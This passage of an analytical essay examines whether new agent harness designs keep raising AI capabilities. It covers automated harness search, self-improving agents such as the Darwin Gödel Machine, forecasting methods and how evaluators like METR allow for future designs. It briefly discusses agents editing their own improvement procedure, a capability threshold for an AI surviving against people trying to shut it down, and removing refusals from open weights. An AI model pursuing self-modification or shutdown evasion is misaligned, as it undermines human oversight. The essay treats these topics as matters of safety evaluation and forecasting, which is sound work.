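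RRSI's success is consistent with Lehmann and Vahdati's uncertain result. They report that RRSI's searches ran for 20 to 40 rounds, while their own study made only two revisions. RRSI also started from an established harness and kept changes only if they passed the rules. More rounds alone would probably not have been enough, since the four earlier methods had the same number of candidates and their gains carried over much less. Wang and colleagues' evolved harness also failed to beat its starting point on held-out command-line tasks.

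### A new principle

None of these searches has clearly produced a new principle rather than a new combination of known methods. The best design from Meta Agent Search combined known kinds of feedback, voting and refinement. The Darwin Gödel Machine added tools and checks that human engineers already used. In Evo-Bench, Sol sent each type of task to its own set of prompts and tools, but Huang and colleagues found that its planning, memory and checking remained primitive. Lehmann and Vahdati's models wrote a wide variety of harnesses, but no revision replaced one with a fundamentally different kind.

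The failure of AI searches to find new principles is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because people rarely find new principles either. Even chain-of-thought prompting, the past design that comes closest to being a new principle, built on earlier work. A search of 20 to 80 rounds would probably miss something so rare. Choosing designs by their immediate scores also works against unusual ideas, which often do badly until someone has refined them. The archives of earlier designs in Meta Agent Search and the Darwin Gödel Machine only partly solve this problem.

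A search for new designs can be valuable even if it only finds new combinations of old methods. Schema is such a combination, and it scored at least 34 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 than ordinary coding harnesses. If models could find combinations that good on their own, they could add a lot to capabilities. Opus 5 did not come close to the human-built harnesses on those games after two rounds of revision, but it might with a longer search.

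### Would better designs speed up the search?

An agent that writes better harnesses might write a better harness for itself, and then use it to find still better ones. For this to continue, each improvement has to lead to another that is nearly as large. Suppose the first improvement is worth one point and each later one is *r* times the size of the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain is

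1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5, the total is two points, and with *r* = 0.9 it is ten. The total grows without limit only if *r* is at least 1. Nobody has measured *r* for harnesses, and it would probably change as the search went on.

There is good evidence that *r* is above zero. Ursekar and colleagues found that Claude Code improved other agents by an average of 3% on its own, and by 8% when it had their tools for reading records and returning to earlier versions. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, access to full records raised the best design's score from 38.7% to 56.7%. In both cases, a better harness for the searching agent led to better designs. But people designed those harness improvements, so the results don't show that a search can find them.

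The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer, because its agents changed the code they used to make further changes. It assumes that an agent that gets better at coding tests also gets better at rewriting itself. This is plausible for coding, but a better harness for legal work might not help an agent write harnesses. Even for coding, the agent that scores best now may not have the best descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants.

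The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also couldn't change how the archive worked or how the program chose parents. The earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents can edit the improvement procedure, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that they achieved gains in several fields. Making the procedure editable removes a fixed part of the loop, but these results don't show that the gains get larger from one round to the next.

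When AI systems search for new designs, testing is likely to slow them down. Lee and colleagues report that testing used more computation than any other part of their search. If testing takes 80% of the time in each round, an agent that proposed new designs instantly would shorten the round by at most 20%. Smaller improvements also require more testing, because detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs. Lehmann and Vahdati's study cost over $18,000, and they estimate that running every version ten times would have cost about $145,000. Better designs could help by making each attempt cheaper or, as AgentSwift does, by predicting which candidates are worth testing. So far, though, automatic searches have often made harnesses more expensive to run, as all five methods in Xia and colleagues' comparison did.

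Better models have probably improved these searches more than better designs have. Lee and colleagues think their method only became practical around early 2026, after coding agents had improved a lot. There could therefore be a longer feedback loop in which better harnesses help people and AI systems do AI research, the research produces better models, and those models write better harnesses. Lehmann and Vahdati consider this possible, but their experiment kept both the models and the coding harness fixed, so it couldn't have detected such a loop. The loop would offer little support for the claim that new designs would keep raising capabilities if models stopped improving, because the designs would contribute by speeding up progress in the models.

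## How fast have useful designs appeared?

If harnesses had started to improve one another, useful designs should be appearing faster and faster. Forecasters who expect steady gains from new designs also assume some rate, at least implicitly. But the rate varies enormously with what they count.

### Releases, designs, principles and points

Software releases give the highest count. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked five open-source coding harnesses from March 2025 to February 2026. Together they put out 1,871 releases, although no project existed for the whole period. The table compares the harnesses with the code editor VS Code and the ordinary command-line tool GitHub CLI. A commit is one saved set of changes to the code.

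| Project | Releases per week | Commits per day | Commits per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 34.2 | 13 |
| Codex | 12.4 | 13.0 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 21.0 | 14 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 19.9 | 14 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 2.8 | 13 |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 47.9 | 421 |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 4.8 | 52 |

OpenCode releases new versions more than 20 times as often as VS Code, but VS Code's developers commit changes more often and bundle hundreds of them into each release.

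Well-known designs are far rarer. Of the twelve from 2020 to 2025 described earlier, one dates from 2020, three from 2022, five from 2023, one from 2024 and two from 2025, an average of two a year. The drop after 2023 could mean that good ideas ran short, that companies put new designs into products instead of papers, or that the best recent designs haven't become famous yet. Counting papers would include more of the recent work, but it would also include every paper that gives an old method a new name.

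New principles are rarer still, with one or perhaps two in those six years (chain-of-thought prompting and Recursive Language Models). Counting principles in working products requires reading the code, because version numbers don't show whether a harness uses tree search or a simple loop with retries. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the code of 13 coding harnesses.

None of these counts measures capability. A forecaster needs to know how much a fixed model gains each year from better designs:

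gain in a year = score with the best harness available at the end of the year − score with the best harness available at the start

Both scores have to come from the same model, tasks and budget. Since the best harness at the end of the year can be an old one, the true gain is never negative. It is zero in any year when no new design beats the existing ones, however many releases and papers appear.

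### One model and 35 releases

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct measurement. They kept the model fixed, using Qwen3-Next-80B, and changed only the version of the harness, Alibaba's Qwen Code. They ran the model on their own server so that no one could update it during the study. They tested 35 releases in order on 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with about the same mix of difficulty as the full set. Each release attempted every task twice, with ten minutes per attempt, for 3,500 attempts in total.

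Newer releases did not reliably solve more tasks than older ones. Releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with the worst solving 23% and the best 39%. One of the earliest versions, v0.0.14, was among the best. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.208 (p = 0.231), where 1 means every release beat the one before and 0 means no trend.

This doesn't rule out progress. With 35 releases, a correlation of 0.208 has a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.51. Given how much the scores varied, that roughly corresponds to a change between a loss of two points and a gain of seven over the whole series, which covers less than seven months. A gain of seven points in that time would have been quite fast.

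Some of the variation between releases is also due to luck. Two attempts by the same release at the same task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. At that level of agreement, the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about ten points by chance. The actual scores spanned 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others, though by less than the difference in their scores.

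The increase in token use is much clearer. The first nine releases used an average of about 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest ones used about 668,000. Three attempts with a late release therefore use about as many tokens as five with an early one. With equal token budgets, the later releases would probably look worse.

Part of the increase came from two changes. The standing instructions and tool descriptions grew, making the first input about 8% longer, and each task took 18% more model calls. Because each call includes the earlier history, these changes should raise token use by roughly 27% to 39%. Longer tool outputs may account for some of the rest. Version 0.1.5, released a day after 0.1.4, used 52% more tokens and solved the same share of tasks. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool outputs to the model.

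The study's set-up may have hidden some gains. Every attempt stopped after ten minutes, so a harness that made more calls was more likely to run out of time. The developers may also have adapted later releases to newer models, which would put those releases at a disadvantage when tested with a fixed older model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues caution that another model might respond differently to the same changes, and that the results may not apply to other harnesses. The study is good evidence that rapid releases don't guarantee progress, but weaker evidence about designs in general.

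### Why many releases can add little

Many changes to a harness don't help it solve harder problems. The largest change in the study, at 14,550 lines, added a new input and output format, and another added support for more languages. Across the five projects, about 30% of commits fixed bugs, and earlier releases must have introduced some of those bugs.

The developers also had no routine way to tell whether a release had made the agent worse. Qwen Code has more than 300 automatic tests, but none runs the agent on a set of realistic tasks. Each release replaced the last even if it was worse, whereas the best-of-*N* model discards bad draws. Most coding harnesses update automatically or press their users to update. Without selection, an agent's performance can rise and fall indefinitely over a long series of releases.

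Testing each release would help, but small gains are hard to detect. Even with 100 attempts per release, as in this study, luck shifts the score by about 2.5 points in either direction. A developer could easily discard a release that was really three points better.

The one hint that new features help was that releases in which they made up more of the changed code tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.438). But when that share rose from one release to the next, the score did not reliably rise. New features also tended to make the harness more expensive to run.

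Broader comparisons don't show a trend either. Gundlach and colleagues, who found the large price differences between harnesses, say they don't have enough data over time to tell how much harnesses have improved or how much further they could improve. They think the field may soon converge on the best available designs and make little progress after that. But they also think there may be plenty of room for innovation, especially if AI systems do some of the inventing.

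### Lindy's law

Without a measured rate, a forecaster can still use the dates of past advances. The blogger Scott Alexander did this for AI as a whole in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was answering people who argue that human-level AI must be far away because language models can't lead to it and a new paradigm is needed.

Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as much longer as it has already lasted. The Transformer appeared in 2017, nine years earlier, so the rule suggests another nine years until an advance of that size. He gave a 25% chance that such an advance would come within three years.

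The three-year figure follows if today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. Suppose the last advance came *t* years ago. The next one is more than *s* years away only if the whole gap is longer than *t* + *s*, which means that less than *t*/(*t* + *s*) of it has passed. At a random moment, the fraction that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability of this is *t*/(*t* + *s*). Therefore:

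P(next advance within *s* years) = 1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*) = *s*/(*t* + *s*)

With *t* = 9 and *s* = 3, this is 3/12, or 25%, as Alexander says. With *s* = 9, it is 50%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he uses the same rule to give a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance (2/9) of ending within two years. Nine years is the median wait, but the rule also gives a 25% chance that the next paradigm takes more than 27 years to arrive, and the average wait is infinite.

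Applied to harness designs, the rule gives very different answers depending on the last advance that counts:

| Last advance | Years ago | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Alexander's example) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Recursive Language Models | 1 | 4 months | 1 year |

Alexander's forecast has the same weakness. The last landmark on his own list is reasoning at the time of use, which he dates to 2024. Counting that as a new paradigm would imply a 25% chance of another within eight months.

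A forecaster can also use every past advance instead of only the latest. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, developed a method for this. In the version given by the blog Entropic Thoughts, if *n* events happened in the past *T* years, the chance of none in the next *s* years is

(1 + *s*/*T*)^−(*n* + 1)

Twelve well-known designs appeared in six years, which implies an 87% chance of at least one more in the following year. Only one new principle appeared in the same period, which implies a 27% chance of another. Neither forecast accounts for how useful the new design or principle would be. LATS, for example, would count as a new design in 2023, even though it did not improve GPT-4's HumanEval score over cheap retries.

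Survivorship bias also distorts the dates. People often recognise an important design only after others have built on it. If someone published the next new principle last year and nobody has noticed, a forecaster who counts from 2022 will expect too long a wait.

### Harder-to-find ideas

Lindy's law doesn't account for how hard people are looking. Alexander mentions the worry that researchers find the easy ideas first, but he expects the growing number of researchers to make up for it. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait.

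Economists have measured both effects in other fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues estimates that research productivity halves every 10 years for chips and every 13 years for the US economy as a whole. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, reviews this work and complementary evidence from other papers. Falling productivity doesn't have to mean stagnation, as the essay *Draft for comment* points out, because growth can stay constant if research effort rises fast enough.

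Effort on harnesses has risen. All five open-source projects released their first versions within seven months of 2025, and together they have more than 1,600 contributors. Effort that starts near zero can grow very quickly for a few years, but after that its growth has to slow. By Bloom and colleagues' reasoning, progress would then slow too, unless AI systems took over much of the work.

The size of that effect depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues describe this with β, which is larger when returns diminish faster. In their model, steady growth equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy. If effort on harnesses doubled every year, the economy's β would give an improvement of about 23% a year, while the β for chips would give a 32-fold improvement a year. Without an estimate of β for harnesses,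 the model can't narrow the forecast.

Such an estimate would be difficult to make for several reasons:

- **Effort is hard to count.** Model calls are getting cheaper, but useful trials are still expensive. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, describe noisy results, records that run to millions of tokens, and edits whose effects are hard to isolate. The 3,500 attempts in the Qwen Code study took several weeks of computation. The number of people who change harnesses may therefore grow much faster than the number of informative trials.
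- **The history is short.** Bloom and colleagues had more than 40 years of data on chips. If research productivity for harnesses also halved every ten years, it would have fallen by only about 24% in the past four, which noise could easily hide.
- **Failed designs are mostly missing from the record**, which hides much of the effort.
- **The unit matters here too.** Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. A rise from 20 to 25 points is 25% growth, while a rise from 80 to 85 is only about 6%. By this measure, a team that adds five points every year looks less and less productive.

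Research productivity could stay constant overall, even as ideas get harder to find within each product line, if people keep starting new lines, as they did with steam power and then electricity. Bloom and colleagues think this is unlikely, because US growth has stayed roughly stable or slowed while total research effort has risen enormously. They allow that it could still be true if only a steady amount of that effort goes into new lines. Among harnesses, Qwen Code's releases are refinements within one line, while Schema is closer to a new one. Slow progress from refinements like Qwen Code's is compatible with large jumps from new lines like Schema.

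Bloom and colleagues' approach fits harnesses better than Lindy's law because it accounts for what is changing, but it needs measurements that nobody has. Lindy's law needs only a date, so it can give a rough default for the next new principle, provided the forecaster says which past advance they started from.

### The missing test

A better test would run the same models with the best harness of each year. It could work like this:

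1. Choose models from several years and keep their weights fixed.
2. For each year, choose the harness that did best on a separate set of tasks, using only versions that existed by the end of that year.
3. Run every model in every harness on held-out tasks that are newer than all of them.
4. Give each combination the same budget and feedback, and include a plain loop that spends the whole budget on repeated attempts.

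The results would form a grid like this one, which uses invented scores:

| | Best harness of 2024 | Best harness of 2025 | Best harness of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 20 | 26 | 28 |
| 2025 model | 45 | 50 | 54 |
| 2026 model | 70 | 71 | 75 |

Leaderboard records mostly pair each year's best model with a harness from about the same time, so in this example they would show scores rising from 20 to 50 to 75. Changing only the model would give 50 of those 55 points. Along each row, better designs add eight points over two years for the oldest model and five for the newest. If real rows rose for old models but stayed flat for new ones, that would be strong evidence of absorption. Rising scores for every model would make the case for continued gains from new designs much stronger.

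Existing studies have tested only a few combinations of models and harnesses. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, 63.2% in SWE-agent with extra tools and 63.7% in its developer's own harness. The survey states that its comparisons are not perfectly controlled. In October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three newer models in three harnesses each, on 642 tasks with 50 minutes per task. The gaps between each model's best and worst harness were 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points.

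Those smaller gaps might reflect absorption, but the two studies used different tests and mostly different harnesses. Two of the three newer models also solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a better design to help. Each study compares harnesses at a single point in time, so neither can give a rate.

The full test would be expensive. If switching harnesses changes the outcome on about 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's study, researchers would need roughly 1,100 tasks per comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gain. The tasks would also have to vary widely in difficulty, so that the oldest model could solve some and the newest would still fail some. Old models may be unable to produce the tool requests that new harnesses expect, so researchers would have to decide which repairs to allow. Companies also withdraw old commercial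 models, so a study covering several years may have to use models with public weights.

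## How should forecasts and safety evaluations allow for designs not yet invented?

A company can test a model before release only in harnesses that already exist. Suppose it won't release a model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and it releases one that solves 10%. If someone builds a harness next year that raises the score to 25%, the model will exceed the limit with the same weights. The company can still restrict access if the model runs only on its own servers, but it can't take back weights it has published. Nobody has measured how much new designs add each year, so evaluators have to choose how much to allow for them without that figure.

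### METR's 2024 study

In March 2024, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published an early attempt to measure how much a model's score rises after modest extra elicitation, which means work to bring out a model's full capabilities. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a faulty one and answering science questions using a browser. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents.

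METR first ran several versions of GPT-4 in a simple harness with a command line and Python. The model solved 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version solved 30%. METR then improved the harness for that version, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final harness, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, picked one. This agent solved 38%, a gain of eight points that was not statistically significant.

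OpenAI's training added about three times as much as METR's work, but it changed the model's weights. Only the last eight points, which came from METR's work, are evidence about harnesses, and the final harness also used about twice as many tokens per step. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work, although it expected substantial room for improvement.

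The estimate could be wrong in either direction. METR chose tasks on which it expected its agents to differ, which probably inflated the gains. But it left out many obvious techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service. The estimate also covers only one team's work on harnesses over roughly a year, so it can't show what thousands of engineers might find in three years.

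### Adding a safety margin

In an example protocol from the same month, METR (2024) recommended adjusting a test score upwards before comparing it with a safety threshold. Evaluators sort tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long. They average the success rates within each level, add up the averages to get *L*, and convert the result to hours:

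*H* = 4^*L* / 60

If a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and none at the last two, *L* is 3.34 and *H* is about 1.7 hours. Suppose better harnesses might later add ten percentage points at each of the five hardest levels. That would raise *L* by 0.5 and double *H*, because 4^0.5 = 2. A cautious evaluator would then compare 3.4 hours with the threshold instead of 1.7.

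METR did not say how large the margin should be. It defended only a very cautious rule, that a model with *H* below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if its developer scaled it up fourfold. By late 2025, METR was measuring leading models at over two hours on a similar scale, so they no longer met the rule's one-hour limit.

Evaluators can't determine the right margin for future designs just by examining a model's failures. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks them to fix "spurious" failures, such as an agent submitting its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. If a failure has no obvious fix, they try in good faith to remove it on practice tasks, then count it against the model if it remains. But METR notes that these "real" failures can also come from inadequate tools, when the right tool would take a lot of work to find. A design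 not yet invented might remove those failures, and the measured score wouldn't reflect that improvement.

METR thought that if a developer's own team failed to get much more out of a model in a month, this was moderately good evidence that nobody else would get huge gains without a large effort. But it added that the team might have missed a simple trick, or that general progress on agents might make the gains much easier later. A month of testing provides little evidence about that later progress.

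METR therefore wanted evaluators to declare that their margin was sufficient and to check the declaration later. Another team could try to beat the score, and someone could compare the projected capabilities with what agents achieved. This is sensible because a record of past margins would eventually show how large margins need to be. But METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it described its guidelines as informed guesses.

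### What evaluators do now

By November 2025, METR was bounding future capabilities by extrapolating a trend. Its main measure was the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. It then projected a range of estimated past growth rates forward to April 2026 and took a value near the top of the results, 13 hours 25 minutes. METR considered a horizon below 20 hours too low for an AI system to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own against people trying to shut it down.

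This bound covers new models as well as new harnesses, but it assumes that progress stays on trend. METR said it could not rule out a break from that trend, for example because of an algorithmic breakthrough.

METR also tried OpenAI's Codex harness, which did much worse than METR's own, with a horizon of less than an hour, although the tasks were not identical. To cover techniques it might have missed, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any method or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Even if accurate, the assurance covered only designs OpenAI already knew about.

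METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) extended the comparison to two more models. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in only 14.5%. Triframe uses some model calls to propose actions and others to rate them before it carries one out. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon. METR notes that both products are mainly for people who check on the agent as it works, while METR's own tasks run without human involvement.

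Evaluators are therefore probably not missing a large gain from well-known coding harnesses, at least on software tasks like these. The comparison is much weaker evidence about a harness such as Schema, which let models test their theories in a way that ordinary coding harnesses did not.

Outside assessors can also make the simpler mistake of setting up a developer's harness incorrectly, and developers can make this less likely by helping them. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave outside assessors a guide to setting up Codex.

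Some published trends don't show how an old model's score would change in a newer harness. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots success on tasks such as simplified self-replication against each model's release date, which only shows how newer models compare with older ones.

Repeating assessments is a more direct safeguard. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during one month. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. If evaluators regularly repeat their tests with the latest harnesses, they have to allow only for designs that might appear before the next assessment. This works for models that a company still controls, but the company can't recall weights that are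 already public if a later assessment finds new risks.

### Why training-compute thresholds miss these gains

Many policy proposals use a model's training computation to decide whether it needs extra scrutiny. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, explains that this measure becomes a poorer guide to capability if users can add a harness after release.

Suppose a law applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25. A new harness design then improves the model's performance on some dangerous task as much as using five times the training compute would. On that task, the system now performs like a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. The law still doesn't apply, because the model's training compute hasn't changed. The harness may use far more computation every time it runs, but the law covers only computation used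 in training.

A regulator could lower the threshold to leave room for such gains. Epoch AI's range for some techniques goes up to a factor of 20, and allowing for that would mean lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 operations. The law would then cover many models that never gain nearly that much. The gains also vary so much between tasks that no single factor would be right. Training compute can still be an easy way to decide which models to test first, as long as nobody assumes that a model below the threshold will stay harmless.

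### A forecast made from guesses about combination

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how fast these gains grow. They wanted to assess the risk from models whose weights are open or stolen, since other people can keep improving the systems around them. They included any method that costs at most 10% as much as the original training and makes the model at most 100 times more expensive to use, which covers fine-tuning as well as harnesses.

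They began with published estimates of compute-equivalent gain, mostly from Davidson and colleagues, and scaled them down to fit an imaginary "average task". If a technique helped with only two of five important kinds of task, for example, they might count two fifths of its gain. They put the gain from web browsing at a factor of 20 on factual questions, so they counted it as 8.

They then had to guess how the techniques combine. If two techniques of the same type have gains *A* and *B*, with *A* the larger, they estimated the joint gain as

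*A* × *B*^*c*

where *c* is 1 if the gains multiply fully and 0 if the second technique adds nothing. They gave retrieval a *c* of only 0.2 because it is so similar to web browsing. Its gain of 2 therefore raised the total from 8 to about 9, instead of 16.

A similar formula combined the five types of technique from Davidson and colleagues' review. They ranked the types from the largest gain, *C*₀, to the smallest, *C*₄, and used a constant *M* to shrink the contribution of each type after the first:

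total gain = *C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴)

By late 2023, their gains for the five types were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplying these gives about 860 million, while their formula gives about 46,000 with their preferred *M* of 0.6. The table shows how much the results depend on *M*. The totals come from their formula, and the yearly rates are their estimates, converted from powers of ten.

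| Constant *M* | Total gain by late 2023 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 4 times |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 46,000 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 40 times |

Lifland and colleagues considered all four values defensible. The central forecast, that enhancements are worth ten times more training compute each year, is therefore mostly a result of choosing 0.6. (One row of their table also seems to break their own rule. They gave a technique for generating training data a *c* of 0, which should have left that type's gain at 30, but the listed total rises to 134. Correcting this would lower the 46,000 to about 19,000.)

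They had almost no evidence about combinations and mentioned only one case, from the question-answering test HotpotQA. ReAct added 9 points to GPT-3.5's score, LATS added 39, and the two together added 49, one point more than the sum of their separate gains. But gains can't keep adding up this way for long on a test with a maximum of 100 points. Another problem is that LATS alone raised their scaffolding total from 7 to 44, even though it did no better than one GPT-4 attempt in Kapoor and colleagues' test.

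Lifland and colleagues said their work contained a lot of guesswork and asked readers not to take their estimated rate too seriously. They suspected that rising spending on computation inflated the estimate and that techniques they had missed lowered it, and they expected the two errors to roughly cancel out. They also expected diminishing returns for any one model, since no enhancement is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommended experiments that combine techniques on the same model, and preferred forecasting actual performance to forecasting compute-equivalent gain.

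The forecast's method is more useful than its estimate, because it makes the assumption about combination explicit and a reader can change that assumption to see how the estimate changes. But the forecast can't support a specific safety margin for harnesses, because it includes fine-tuning and ranges from a factor of 4 to 40 a year.

### Counting the same gain twice

Even a forecaster who knew the true rate could easily misuse it. Suppose the length of task that AI systems can complete triples each year when evaluators always use the same harness, and quadruples when they use the best harness available at the time. New designs then contribute a factor of 4/3, or about 1.33, each year.

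A forecaster might look at the 4-times trend, decide that it neglects future designs, and multiply it by 1.33. But that trend already includes new designs, because each year's measurement used harnesses that did not exist the year before. The error compounds:

| Years ahead | Same harness | Best harness of each date | Designs counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 4 times | 5.3 times |
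| 2 | 9 times | 16 times | 28 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 64 times | 152 times |

After three years, the double-counted forecast is more than twice as high as it should be. The trend already includes designs that nobody has invented yet, provided people keep finding them at about the past rate. A trend in crop yields includes future fertilisers in the same way.

A forecaster may have good reason to expect that rate to change. If AI systems are about to speed up the search for designs, the yearly factor might rise from 1.33 to 1.5. The correct forecast is then 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times a year, not 4 × 1.5 = 6.

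Published charts don't always make clear which kind of trend they show. METR has mostly used simple, general-purpose harnesses and changed them only occasionally, so its time-horizon trend may be closer to the first column than the second. Someone using it to forecast the best available systems could justify a small addition for better harnesses, but METR's comparisons with Claude Code and Codex don't support a large one.

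### When a separate allowance is right

A forecast of what an existing model will do later should start from the model's current capability and allow only for new designs. The trend in new models is irrelevant because this model's weights stay the same. If designs multiply capability by a hypothetical 1.33 a year, an evaluator who will retest a model in six months needs an allowance of about 15%. Someone deciding whether to publish the weights might need to look five years ahead, when designs would have multiplied the model's capability by about 4.2.

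The allowance should be even larger for models whose weights are open or stolen, because other people can fine-tune these models as well as build harnesses for them. They can also remove a model's refusals. If the evaluator counted refusals as failures, no harness test would show what the model can do without them.

The other clear case is a general pause in training, which would stop the part of the trend that comes from better weights. People would still invent new designs, and cheaper computation would let them run more attempts. But designs might add to capabilities more slowly than they have in the past, because some worked only once models had become good enough to use them, and better models have helped people search for new ones.

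All these calculations assume that a new design helps an old model as much as it helps a new one. The models in Lin and colleagues' study gained very different amounts from updated harnesses, so a margin from one model may not suit another. Testing old models in new harnesses, as in the grid in the previous section, would replace the invented 1.33 with a measurement.

### How earlier forecasts did

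In his essay "What 2026 Looks Like", written in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described how AI might develop. He expected developers to link models into "bureaucracies", in which one model might call another and a third might review the work. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said these bureaucracies are basically what people now call agent frameworks.

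*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024. It rated 19 as totally correct, 9 as ambiguous or partly correct and 7 as wrong. (The summary table gives 8 and 6 for the last two, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The predictions also covered politics, chips and revenue, so these totals don't show how accurate the passages about bureaucracies were.

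Those passages would score fairly well on the same scale, where 2 means right, 1 means ambiguous or nearly right, and 0 means wrong. The scores below are rough judgements.

| Prediction | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024, bureaucracies do impressive things but aren't reliable on most tasks | SWE-agent fixed 18% of the bugs in its test, and METR's best GPT-4 agent solved 38% of fairly easy tasks | 2 |
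| In 2024, long streams of written thought work much less well than people hoped, even with fine-tuning | This was true of AutoGPT, but o1-preview reasoned at length and did well | 1 |
| In 2025, developers care more about running models longer in bureaucracies than about making them bigger | Longer runs and harnesses became very important, but much of the extra reasoning happened inside a single model | 1 |

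This is impressive for 2021, when there were hardly any such systems to extrapolate from. Kokotajlo told Collier that he reasoned through the obvious next steps and felt he had been lucky with the exact years. But he also expected developers to train models to work in bureaucracies, as they later did. So his success is evidence that a forecaster can foresee a broad kind of design, but not that new designs keep adding capability when the models themselves don't improve.

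A 2023 prediction depended much more on designs. In a comment on Fowler's post about scaffolded language models, a reader thought it more than 50% likely that GPT-4 with proper scaffolding would be enough for about human-level general intelligence. Another reader there said they would be very surprised if it were.

More than three years later, nobody has demonstrated such a system. If we treat the prediction as a forecast for October 2026, it was wrong, but the reader gave it a probability of just over 50%, so the forecast was only slightly worse than a coin toss. However, the reader set no deadline and no test for "about human level", so the prediction can't be shown to be wrong. Since a harness can contain any program, someone could always reply that the right scaffolding hasn't been found yet.

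The absence of a GPT-4 system at that level is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most developers moved on to better models instead of spending three years building harnesses for GPT-4. It does show that people did not find the necessary design while GPT-4 was a leading model and they had strong reason to look. A more useful prediction would have specified the tasks, a score, a budget and a date.
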